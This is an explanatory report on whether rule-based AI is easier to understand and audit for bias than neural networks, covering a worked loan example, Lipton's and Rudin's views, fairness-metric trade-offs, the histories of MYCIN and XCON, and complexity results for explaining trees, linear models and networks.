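# Whether rule-based AI is easier to understand than neural networks, and how people inspect learned systems for bias

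## What understanding and bias mean for rule sets and neural networks

Rule-based artificial intelligence systems make decisions by applying if-then rules, such as "if the applicant has missed three payments, refuse the loan". People can write the rules by hand, as the builders of expert systems (programs that capture a specialist's knowledge) did from the 1970s, or a learning algorithm can extract them from past cases. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Organisations can use either kind of system to decide about credit, medical treatment or bail, and the people affected want to know how the system reached a decision and whether it treats some groups worse than others.

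Rule sets are generally considered easier to understand and to check for bias than neural networks. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that hides race from the algorithm screening its mortgage applications, yet sees approvals of black applicants keep falling. They write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it relies on whether applicants once lived in poor areas. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) likewise describes decision trees and rule-based models as highly interpretable, and lists multilayer neural networks among the models that typically lack this interpretability.

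Examples like the mortgage case tend to be small. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a summary of the common view from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ends with a question that this view leaves open. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to inspect than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but it is unclear whether the same holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. The same question applies to neural networks, and nobody can answer it without first defining "easier to inspect".

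### One loan decision in five forms

A hypothetical bank considers each applicant's missed payments, share of income that goes to debts, yearly income, and savings. Its policy can be written as five rules.

1. If the applicant has missed three or more payments, refuse.
2. If debts take more than 40% of income, refuse.
3. If income is $50,000 or more, approve.
4. If savings are $10,000 or more, approve.
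5. If none of the above applies, refuse.

Read as a **rule set**, these are separate statements that a person can apply one at a time, with a default rule at the end for applicants no other rule covers. But the rules can conflict. Suppose an applicant, Dana, earns $60,000, spends 30% of it on debts, has $4,000 saved and has missed three payments. The missed-payments rule would refuse her, and the income rule would approve her. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call this negative overlap, and their formal definition of a rule set requires a tie-breaking strategy to resolve it. If refusal wins at this bank, a reader who wants to know what the income rule does must also consider both refusal rules. Four pairs of rules can clash here (two refusals times two approvals). With 500 refusal rules and 500 approval rules, there would be 250,000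 pairs to check. Siala and colleagues also ran well-known rule-learning tools and found that they produce rule sets with such overlaps or with redundant conditions.

A **rule list** avoids the clash by fixing an order. The bank starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies, so Dana's application ends at the missed-payments rule. But most rules then have conditions that their wording leaves out, because a rule applies only if no earlier rule did. The savings rule now means "approve if savings are at least $10,000, the applicant has missed fewer than three payments, debts take no more than 40% of income, and income is below $50,000." A rule in position 400 would have 399 unwritten conditions.

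The same policy also makes a small **decision tree**, in which each answer selects the next question:

```
Three or more missed payments?
  yes: refuse
  no:  debts above 40% of income?
         yes: refuse
         no:  income of $50,000 or more?
                yes: approve
                no:  savings of $10,000 or more?
                       yes: approve
                       no:  refuse
```

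Every applicant follows one path to one of five endpoints, so the tree can't give an applicant conflicting decisions. Siala and colleagues treat a tree as a special case of a rule set, with one rule per path. The order of the questions affects the tree's size. If the bank asked about income first, it would have to repeat the missed-payments and debt questions on both branches, and the tree would grow to seven endpoints without changing any decision.

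An **additive model** drops the if-then form. In the version that Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, describe, each input gets its own curve and the model adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{missed payments}) + f_2(\text{debt share}) + f_3(\text{income}) + f_4(\text{savings})$$

The bank approves when the score is above zero. Let $\beta_0$ be −1. Let $f_1$ drop from 0 to −4 at three missed payments and $f_2$ drop from 0 to −4 once debts pass 40% of income. Let $f_3$ rise from 0 to 2 at $50,000 of income and $f_4$ rise from 0 to 2 at $10,000 of savings. These values reproduce the policy exactly. Dana's score is −1 − 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 = −3, so the bank refuses. Curves learned from data are often smooth, but a reader can plot and study them in the same way. Some additive models also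 include a term for each pair of inputs, which means up to six extra plots for this bank and up to 4,950 for a model with a hundred inputs.

Last comes a tiny **neural network**. To keep it small, let it receive yes-or-no answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: $m$ for three or more missed payments, $d$ for debts above 40%, $i$ for income of at least $50,000 and $s$ for savings of at least $10,000. Between input and output sit two intermediate values, or hidden units:

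$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.9i + 0.4s - 1.6m - 1.3d)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.3i + 1.1s - 1.2m - 1.5d)$$
$$\text{score} = 0.8h_1 + 0.7h_2 - 0.5$$

For Dana, $m$ and $i$ are 1 and the rest are 0. Both sums are negative, so both hidden units are 0 and the score is −0.5, which is again a refusal. The network and the rules give the same decision on all sixteen possible combinations of answers. The bank therefore has five descriptions of one policy, which differ only in what a reader can learn from them.

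### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He divided transparency into three properties.

The strictest standard, simulatability, requires that a person can take the inputs and the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. All five forms of the loan decision meet it, including the network, which takes about a minute with a pencil. The standard can be applied to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one decision, and in trees these can differ enormously. A full tree with twenty levels of questions has over a million endpoints, but each applicant answers only twenty questions.

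A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a plain meaning. The condition "savings of $10,000 or more" has one, but the hidden unit $h_1$ is some mixture of income and savings minus some mixture of missed payments and debt, a combination bankers have no word for. Lipton adds that the inputs themselves must make sense, and that a weight that looks intuitive can mislead. For instance, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

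Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs), training provably converges to a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

The plain meanings that make rules decomposable also deserve some suspicion. A forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, points out that replacing the label "savings" with a random string doesn't change how the program behaves. The label records what its author intended, but doesn't guarantee what the variable tracks in the world. One commenter thought the title went too far, because five unlabelled parameters are obviously easier to understand than 5,000, though neither a system with a trillion parameters nor one with a quadrillion is interpretable.

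Lipton had reached a similar view about size. Because human capacity is limited whatever the notation, he wrote that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". An unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The loan example supports this, since the network has only eleven numbers and nobody is likely to work through 2,000 rules by hand. But Lipton argued from a definition and tested no readers, and his conclusion holds only for simulatability. A list of 2,000 rules may still be decomposable, unlike the two-unit network. Decomposability does not always favour the simpler model either. Lipton notes that a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, while the network can work on raw data that people recognise.

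Recent work on learned rules supports the distinction between understanding a single rule and understanding a whole model. According to *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026), earlier learning algorithms often produced too many rules to interpret easily. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods (RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS) that combine the contributions of many rules, and refits them on five datasets. Each rule was readable, but reconstructing a prediction was harder because rules about the same input could push in opposite directions or cluster at neighbouring thresholds. For example, the bank's model might award points for income above $40,000, more above $50,000 and a few more above $60,000, while other rules subtract some of them. A reader could not then tell from any single rule how the bank treats income. The paper counts these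 patterns but does not measure how well people handle them.

### Explaining one decision or the whole model

A local explanation, such as "You have missed three payments", accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. The additive model provides both. Its income curve, which is the same for everybody, is global. Income's contribution to a particular score is local, and is +2 for Dana and 0 for someone who earns $40,000.

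Large neural networks are difficult to explain globally, so much of the work on them aims at local explanations. These can be fragile. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel in an image may greatly alter a map of the pixels that matter most. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish explanations drawn from the decision process from rationalisations that a second system builds afterwards from observed inputs and outputs. Even explanations drawn from the process can be unreadable. Sheh and Monteath observe that one could print every weight and activation in a network, but the printout would be useless for all but trivial problems.

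Local explanations can miss bias because a thousand refusals can each come with a sensible reason and still fall mostly on one group.

### Rudin's case for small models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read, rather than opaque models with explanations attached.

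Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and starting again. She hypothesizes that a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that these probably include a simple one. *NeuroRule* (2026) suggests that some loss of accuracy can remain. On three clinical benchmarks, rule sets evolved to imitate neural networks mostly levelled off slightly below the networks' accuracy on familiar data, though they did better than the networks on data unlike the training set. For images, where deep networks perform much better, the readable alternative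 Rudin describes is itself a neural network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures.

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that is widely used in American courts and draws on more than 130 factors. The comparison shows that a very short list can match a long secret formula, but COMPAS is not a neural network. Rudin says that experts designed it and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

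Rudin also objects to using a second model to explain an opaque one. If the second model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even close agreement would not show how the original works. Age and criminal history correlate with race in all the recidivism datasets she has used, so an explanation model could closely match a risk score with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black" even if the score never used race.

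All of this is a case for *small* models. The learning problem that Rudin sets out puts a price on size:

$$\min_f \;\big[\,\text{error rate}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)\,\big]$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. She cites the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and criticises earlier methods for using 200 conditions when five would be enough. She and Lipton agree on that much.

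She does allow one kind of large model. Suppose a bank has hundreds of refusal rules and approves everyone whom none of them catches. A refused client needs to see only one rule, because that rule is enough to justify the refusal. This depends on how the rules are laid out. Under the five loan rules, someone with low income and low savings is refused because no approval rule applied, so a full explanation would have to cover every approval rule. An auditor comparing how two groups are treated would need the whole set of rules under either layout.

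### Two senses of bias

People call a model biased for two different reasons. It may systematically treat groups differently, or it may rely on a feature that should not matter.

Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that researchers found had picked up on the word "portable" in the image. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. A feature like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, is called a shortcut. Relying on it is a fault even if every demographic group fares equally well. Rudin writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, but she offers no test of this prediction about what people notice.

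There are several ways to measure differences between groups. Suppose the bank could learn whether each applicant would have repaid a loan, and sorted 1,000 people from each of two groups on that basis. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused | 320 | 160 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 40 |
| Would repay, approved | 520 | 760 |

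The *flag rate* is the share of a group that the model marks as risky, which here means the share refused. It is 40% for group A (400 of 1,000) and 20% for group B. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who would have repaid but were refused. It is 13.3% for group A (80 of 600) and 5% for group B (40 of 800). The *false discovery rate* is the share of refusals that were mistakes. It is 20% for both groups (80 of 400 in group A and 40 of 200 in group B). A refusal is therefore equally reliable for both groups, but applicants who would have repaid are more than two and a half times as likely to be refused if they belong to group A.

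No better choice of model makes this go away. Write $p$ for the base rate, the share of a group that would default, which is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. There are two ways to count wrongful refusals per applicant, and they must agree:

$$\text{flag rate} \times \text{false discovery rate} = \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - p)$$

For group A both sides come to 0.08, and for group B to 0.04. If all three measures were equal across the groups, $1-p$ would also have to be equal, but it differs. The exception is a model that never wrongly refuses anyone, which makes both sides zero. A perfect predictor does this, but its flag rates would still differ, because they would equal the base rates of 40% and 20%. When prediction is imperfect, making one measure equal across the groups changes another. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its false discovery rate at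 20%, the bank could refuse only 150 people in that group, and it would catch 120 future defaulters instead of 320.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used an equation closely related to this one to explain a public dispute over the COMPAS risk score. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings hold. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, a score that is equally reliable for both groups must have different error rates for each.

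*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. It considers three conditions: a given score means the same probability in each group, people who go on to default get the same average score in each group, and people who repay also get the same average score in each group. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases is close to true. The theorem doesn't depend on how the score is computed, so it applies equally to a five-rule list and a neural network.

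Choosing among the measures is a moral question. One argument for comparing false positive rates is that they show who is harmed by the model's mistakes, but *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal rates as a measure of fairness. None of the measures can be worked out from the five loan rules alone, because the rates depend on who applies and who repays.

### A proxy in the loan rules

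Suppose the bank adds a rule at the top that refuses any applicant who lives in postal district 7. If 60% of group A's applicants and 10% of group B's live there, this rule on its own refuses 600 of every 1,000 applicants from group A and 100 of every 1,000 from group B, even though it doesn't refer to either group. The district is then a proxy, an input that stands in for group membership because it correlates with it.

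Anyone can read that rule, but the 60% and 10% figures describe the town and appear nowhere in the model. A reviewer who did not know the town might approve the rule as a sensible response to past losses. Still, the reviewer can see that the rule uses the district and can look up the missing facts in census figures. In a large network, the district's influence would be spread across the weights, and the reviewer would have to look for it in other ways, such as changing the district on an application and seeing whether the decision changes.

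District 7 is an easy case because the whole correlation is in one rule. Many inputs that each correlate only weakly with a group can together identify its members with high accuracy, so deleting the race column from a dataset often achieves little. If such a proxy were spread over 2,000 rules about rent, length of tenancy, phone contracts and branch visits, a reader could check every rule and find none to object to.

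## What happened when rule-based expert systems grew large

The loan policy in the previous section had five rules, but expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s had hundreds or thousands. People who worked on two of these systems, MYCIN and XCON, described in detail what they could and could not understand about them. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised physicians on bacterial infections. XCON worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation.

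### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, thought that physicians would want reasonable explanations as well as good advice. According to Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), they chose a simple, uniform rule format that they expected to be easy to change. The statistical programs of the time did not follow an expert's steps, and users found them hard to understand.

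MYCIN uses backward chaining, working from the question it has to answer back to the facts it needs. To identify the organism causing a patient's meningitis, the program collects every rule that could name an organism and tries them in numerical order. Each condition in a rule becomes a new question, and the program looks for rules that could answer it. If no rule can, the program prompts the physician for the answer.

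Rule 543, the steroids rule, has four conditions: the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial (no laboratory test has identified the organism), the cause is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. If all four hold, the rule gives some support to *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) as the cause. These numbers, called certainty factors, show the strength of that support.

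Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's 23rd question is whether the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The physician types WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN prints Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN prints Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third WHY displays Rule 543, with three of its conditions already established and the one about steroids still open. The physician then answers no to question 23.

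After the consultation, the physician can ask how MYCIN concluded that the patient had not received steroids. The program cites Rule 395 and question 23. It never asked about steroids directly, so a physician who had answered question 23 without considering the patient's medication could catch the mistake from this explanation.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how the WHY and HOW commands work. During a consultation, the program builds a "history tree" in which each node is a goal and records which rules the program tried, whether each one succeeded and, if not, why it failed. WHY moves up the tree to the goal that a question serves, and HOW moves down to the rules or answers that settled a goal. The programmers built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, so the program can print any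 rule in English without a separately written explanation.

The rules MYCIN cites are therefore the ones it used. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, its answers are explanations drawn from the decision process rather than rationalisations by a second system.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation commands and was surprised by how little they could help students.

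Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Anyone can read the rule, but MYCIN doesn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A reader who doesn't know this can't tell when to break the rule. Clancey points out that a doctor might have to ignore the risk to a child's teeth if the infection could kill the child. Asking the experts did not always help, because physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct.

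This problem arises even with a single rule, whatever the size of the system, and it makes bias harder to find. The tetracycline rule treats children differently from adults, and a reviewer can see that this is justified only by knowing that the drug can stain developing teeth. The loan rule about postal district 7 posed the same difficulty, because the facts that would show it was unfair were in the census rather than in the rule.

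The certainty factors are also hard to interpret. Clancey found that those in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A high number could mean that an organism was likely or that overlooking it would be dangerous, so a reader can't assume that the 0.4 for *E. coli* is simply a probability.

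Other gaps appear only when one looks at several rules together. Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, applies when the patient has meningitis, the evidence is circumstantial, the cause is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The order of these conditions determines what MYCIN investigates first, although in logic the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference. The first three conditions steer the diagnosis from the general to the particular, and the age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the last condition is evidence about the organism, and nothing in the rule marks it as different. The vast majority of the rules Clancey studied had just one condition left when he set aside those that steered the diagnosis or screened out questions.

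The order of the rules also matters, but that order is arbitrary. MYCIN checks for alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543, and the rules are numbered in the order people entered them. A student could easily mistake this sequence for medical strategy.

Rule 86's first condition is that nobody knows whether an organism can grow in oxygen. The program tries this rule only after the ordinary rules on that subject, so the condition means that no other rule has reached a conclusion. A reader therefore has to check all the other rules to find out when Rule 86 applies.

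The words in the rules also changed meaning as the system grew, which Clancey calls concept broadening. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. The program still gave correct results because each new rule linked the data to something its author wanted to influence, but later readers could no longer rely on the label.

Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify. This is an insider's observation, and he doesn't say how many people tried or what they attempted. Although he had worked on the project for years, he needed many hours with the authors to work out what the rules' conditions were for when he reorganised them into a new system, NEOMYCIN.

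However, he found these problems largely by reading the rules and questioning the people who wrote them. In a postscript, he credits MYCIN's explicit rules with letting people examine and improve what the program contained.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Strategy* is the plan for deciding which questions and hypotheses to consider first. *Structure* consists of the categories the plan relies on, such as common and unusual causes of a disease. *Support* consists of the facts that justify a rule.

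The support for the steroids rule, Rule 543, is that steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. The structural knowledge is that steroid use is one of several conditions that make someone a compromised host, and that the organisms in the rule belong to a family that rarely causes meningitis. The strategy is to look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses. Rule 543 contains none of this, and MYCIN doesn't even contain the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

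NEOMYCIN separated strategy from medical facts. One of its general rules was to pursue unusual causes if there were any, and a separate classification of diseases listed the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. A reader could find the plan in one place, without reconstructing it from the order of conditions in dozens of rules. The separation was incomplete, because some of NEOMYCIN's general rules still depended on an unexplained order. Clancey also compared several other expert systems and found that none of them represented support.

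By 1993 Clancey had come to doubt that better notation could solve the problem. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) adopts the view that the transparency of a "glass box" design is "a relation between the design and the practices of a community". The same list of rules could be clear to the specialists who wrote it and unclear to a newly qualified doctor. To use a classification of diseases well, a student would need to learn why doctors classify diseases at all, when the classification misleads and how specialists settle disagreements about it.

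He also wrote that, with hindsight, he would instead have started by giving MYCIN to medical students and challenging them to find cases in the clinic that defeated it, then to explain why it failed. He never ran this exercise, but it wouldn't require the program to be made of rules.

### How XCON's rules interacted

MYCIN's rule base was hard to understand even at a moderate size. XCON provides evidence of what happens when a rule base keeps growing. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on XCON in December 1978. His papers call it R1, but Digital called it XCON internally (Polit 1984, *R1 and Beyond*).

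The program R1 added whatever was missing from a customer's computer order, such as a cable or cabinet space for the modules, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. McDermott's *R1* (1980) reports that the program had to handle about 420 components, with an average of eight relevant properties each. By then it had 772 rules, 480 of which dealt directly with configuration. McDermott's *The Formative Years* dates its regular use in manufacturing from January 1980.

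Unlike the loan rules, which only read an application, XCON's rules also change the facts that other rules read. The program keeps a description of the order and the half-built computer in a shared *working memory*. At each step, it finds all the rules whose conditions match that description, selects one (a process called *conflict resolution*), and carries out its action, which usually changes the memory.

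Four rules that McDermott prints show the effect. In simplified form they are:

- **A.** If a module in a cabinet has room for a power supply and no supply is available, add one to the order.
- **B.** If a module has room for a power supply and one is available, install it.
- **C.** If the module is a unibus adaptor (which connects peripheral devices), a supply is available and the right regulator is not, add the regulator to the order.
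- **D.** If the module is a unibus adaptor and both parts are available, install both.

Suppose a customer orders an adaptor but neither a power supply nor a regulator. At first only rule A matches, so the program adds a supply. Now B and C both match. The program applies the rule for the more specialised situation, which is C, and adds a regulator. Next, B and D match. D requires everything B requires plus the regulator, so the program applies D and installs both parts.

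Rule B never applies to an adaptor as long as C and D exist, even though it appears to cover every module. If a maintainer deleted C by mistake, the program would use B, which nobody had changed, to install the supply without a regulator.

A rule can also affect rules that run in a later stage of the program. Suppose the customer did order a regulator, but a new rule in an earlier stage assigns it to another device. When the program reaches the power supplies, it finds no regulator available and orders another. The four rules haven't changed, but they produce a different result because the contents of memory are different. To check for this kind of problem, a reader must think about sequences of rules, whereas the conflicts in the loan example involved only pairs.

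McDermott limited such effects by dividing the task into 84 small subtasks, called contexts, with about eight rules each. A rule could apply only while its own context was active. XCON had 666 rules, not counting those that only print results. Those rules form about 221,000 pairs, but only about 2,400 of the pairs share a context. He reported that harmful side effects were rare and that most stayed within one context.

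Each of XCON's rules was still readable, but nobody could easily follow a whole configuration by hand, so the program had lost simulatability even for a single decision. In 20 sample orders, it applied an average of 847 rules per order, not counting those that printed the results.

### How people found XCON's mistakes

McDermott first asked Digital's specialists how they configured computers. They could describe the main steps but were poor at listing the exceptions, and they often assured him that they had left nothing out. Once the program could process orders, they looked at its results and asked how it could have made such mistakes. The missing conditions then seemed obvious to them.

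The formal check in late 1979 also examined the program's output. A team of six experts reviewed its configurations for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in the program's knowledge, and McDermott corrected the rules responsible. Experts then reviewed over 300 more orders and judged all but nine of the configurations acceptable.

Readable rules helped once somebody had noticed a mistake. Its context was usually obvious, and McDermott could quickly find the rule at fault. He would ask the expert what the program should have done and which fact should have led it to do that. This suggests that people can use rules to trace a known fault even if they wouldn't have found it by reading the rules. But this is one builder's account of his own program, and he did not compare tracing known mistakes with reading the rules to find errors.

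Checking results can miss errors in rules that the test cases don't use. About 210 of the 666 rules played no part in any of the 20 sample orders, so those runs would not have revealed an error in one of them. A lending or hospital system might similarly have a rule that affects only a small group of people, none of whom appear in the test cases.

### From 772 rules to 6,200

In 1980 McDermott considered it "quite easy" to refine and extend a system of this kind. He usually repaired a faulty rule by copying it and adding a condition for the exception. This was convenient, but it turned one rule into two, and the program depended on conflict resolution to choose between them. In the first four months of such repairs, the number of configuration rules almost tripled.

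Seven years later, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gave a different assessment. It reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change.

The contrast between the two reports is some of the best historical evidence that readable rules do not keep a large system manageable. XCON had organised its rules into contexts from early on, so its later trouble did not come from a complete lack of organisation. But size was not the only thing that had changed, and even a small rule base would be hard to maintain if half of it changed every year. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) supports this caution, as it attributes the limited use of legal expert systems partly to the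 difficulty of adapting them when the law changes, which happens at irregular and unpredictable intervals.

These histories also don't include a neural network that did the same job, so we can't tell from them whether a network trained to configure computers would have been harder or easier to correct than 6,200 rules. They are about maintenance, and a team that struggles to predict the effect of a change might still be able to spot a rule that treats customers unfairly.

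Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. This approach divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise in part of the product range, whose details had become too complex for one person to maintain. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential for easier maintenance while Digital was still writing it, so their assessment does not cover how maintainers fared with the finished system.

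### The case for better-organised rules

In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call the upkeep of XCON a "nightmare". They argue that a major cause was that nobody had clearly specified what each rule was for. A maintainer could read a rule's conditions and action without knowing whether it expressed an ordinary policy, handled an exception or only prepared the memory for another rule. The paper doesn't conclude that large rule bases must become this hard to maintain.

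Their own system, CLASP, separates the purpose of a rule from how it is carried out. The action of every rule is a named operation, such as "display the car's status". Separate methods describe what to do in particular situations, such as low tyre pressure or low brake fluid. Each operation also defines how the system should choose among its methods. For a car's warning display, the system should run every method that applies, since the driver needs to know about every fault.

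In XCON, "install a power supply" could be an operation with one method for modules in general and another for unibus adaptors. Its definition would specify that the more specific method takes priority. A maintainer would then see the exception next to the general case and know how the program chooses between them.

CLASP also has a precise test of which of two methods is more specific. Method 2 is more specific than method 1 if both belong to the same operation and method 1 applies in every situation where method 2 does. CLASP works this out from the definitions of the terms, so it can recognise a special case even if the two methods use different words.

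Yen and colleagues illustrate these benefits with a simple example rather than a rule base the size of XCON. Their argument is plausible because it addresses faults found in real systems, but it doesn't show how far the improvement would extend.

Making everything explicit can also have drawbacks. Clancey's example is NEOMYCIN's advice to begin with general questions. A programmer could replace this advice with the exact circumstances in which a doctor follows it, such as being in a hurry when the finding in question is rare. The program would then need data on how common each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it might not begin with general questions in other situations where they would be useful.

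Good organisation may also help a maintainer more than someone looking for bias. Modules let a specialist change the rules for power supplies without reading the rest. In a lending system built the same way, the specialists could each miss a proxy for a protected trait such as race if it was spread over several modules.

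## What has been proved about explaining rules, trees and networks

The accounts of MYCIN and XCON come from insiders and cover only two programs. Some computer scientists have looked for a comparison that doesn't depend on a particular program or reader. They treat explaining a decision as a problem for a computer to solve, and ask how quickly the work grows as the model gets bigger. If a computer can always find an explanation quickly for one type of model but not for another, they count the first type as more interpretable.

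*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to compare decision trees, linear models and neural networks. The models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no decision, like the small loan network described earlier.

### Four questions about a decision

In the loan network's notation, Dana has $m = 1$ (three missed payments), $d = 0$ (low debts), $i = 1$ (high income) and $s = 0$ (low savings), and the bank refuses her.

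A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. For a model $M$ and an applicant $x$, a set $S$ of inputs is a sufficient reason if

$$M(y) = M(x) \text{ for every } y \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

For Dana, $m = 1$ is a sufficient reason on its own, because the bank refuses everyone with three missed payments. Barceló and colleagues study four questions:

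1. **Check a sufficient reason.** Does a given set of values fix the decision?
2. **Find the smallest sufficient reason.** Is there one with at most $k$ values? For Dana, one is enough.
3. **Find the smallest change.** Can changing at most $k$ inputs reverse the decision? For Dana, changing $m$ to 0 does so. This is a formal version of asking for a counterfactual.
4. **Count the outcomes.** If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? With $m = 0$, the bank approves three of the eight combinations.

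A computer can check Dana's sufficient reason in the decision tree by deleting every branch that contradicts $m = 1$ and looking for a remaining endpoint labelled "approve". There is none. This check takes at most one pass through a tree of any size.

The most direct way to check a proposed reason in the network is to try all eight combinations of the other three inputs. The highest score is −0.36, so the bank refuses in every case. But if a network had 100 inputs and the proposed reason fixed ten of them, there would be $2^{90}$ combinations to try. At a billion per second, that would take about 39 billion years. Other methods can avoid much of this work for some networks, but no known method is fast for all of them.

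### How hard each question is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model itself.

**P** contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems where a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly, even if finding the evidence takes much longer. For example, if someone proposes a small change to Dana's application, running the network once will show whether the change reverses the decision. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

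**coNP** contains problems where a "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a single counterexample proves that a proposed reason is not sufficient. **$\Sigma_2^p$** contains problems that would be in NP if the computer could also get instant answers to NP problems. Finding a network's smallest sufficient reason belongs to this class, because there are many candidates and even checking one is hard. **#P** contains problems that involve counting solutions.

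| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count the outcomes | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks, if these classes differ in difficulty. Most computer scientists believe that they do, but nobody has proved it.

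A computer can easily find the smallest change to an applicant's answers that would reverse a tree's decision. It goes to each endpoint with the opposite decision, counts how many answers on the path there differ from the applicant's, and takes the lowest count. For a linear model, it can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the current decision and change the strongest ones first. Neither method works for a network, where the effect of one input can depend on many others.

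Linear models are easier to explain than trees when the task is to find the smallest sufficient reason, but harder when it is to count outcomes. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can still quickly and closely approximate the count for a linear model, which is impossible for networks in general under standard assumptions.

They also showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, given a further unproved assumption and limits on how many digits the weights can have.

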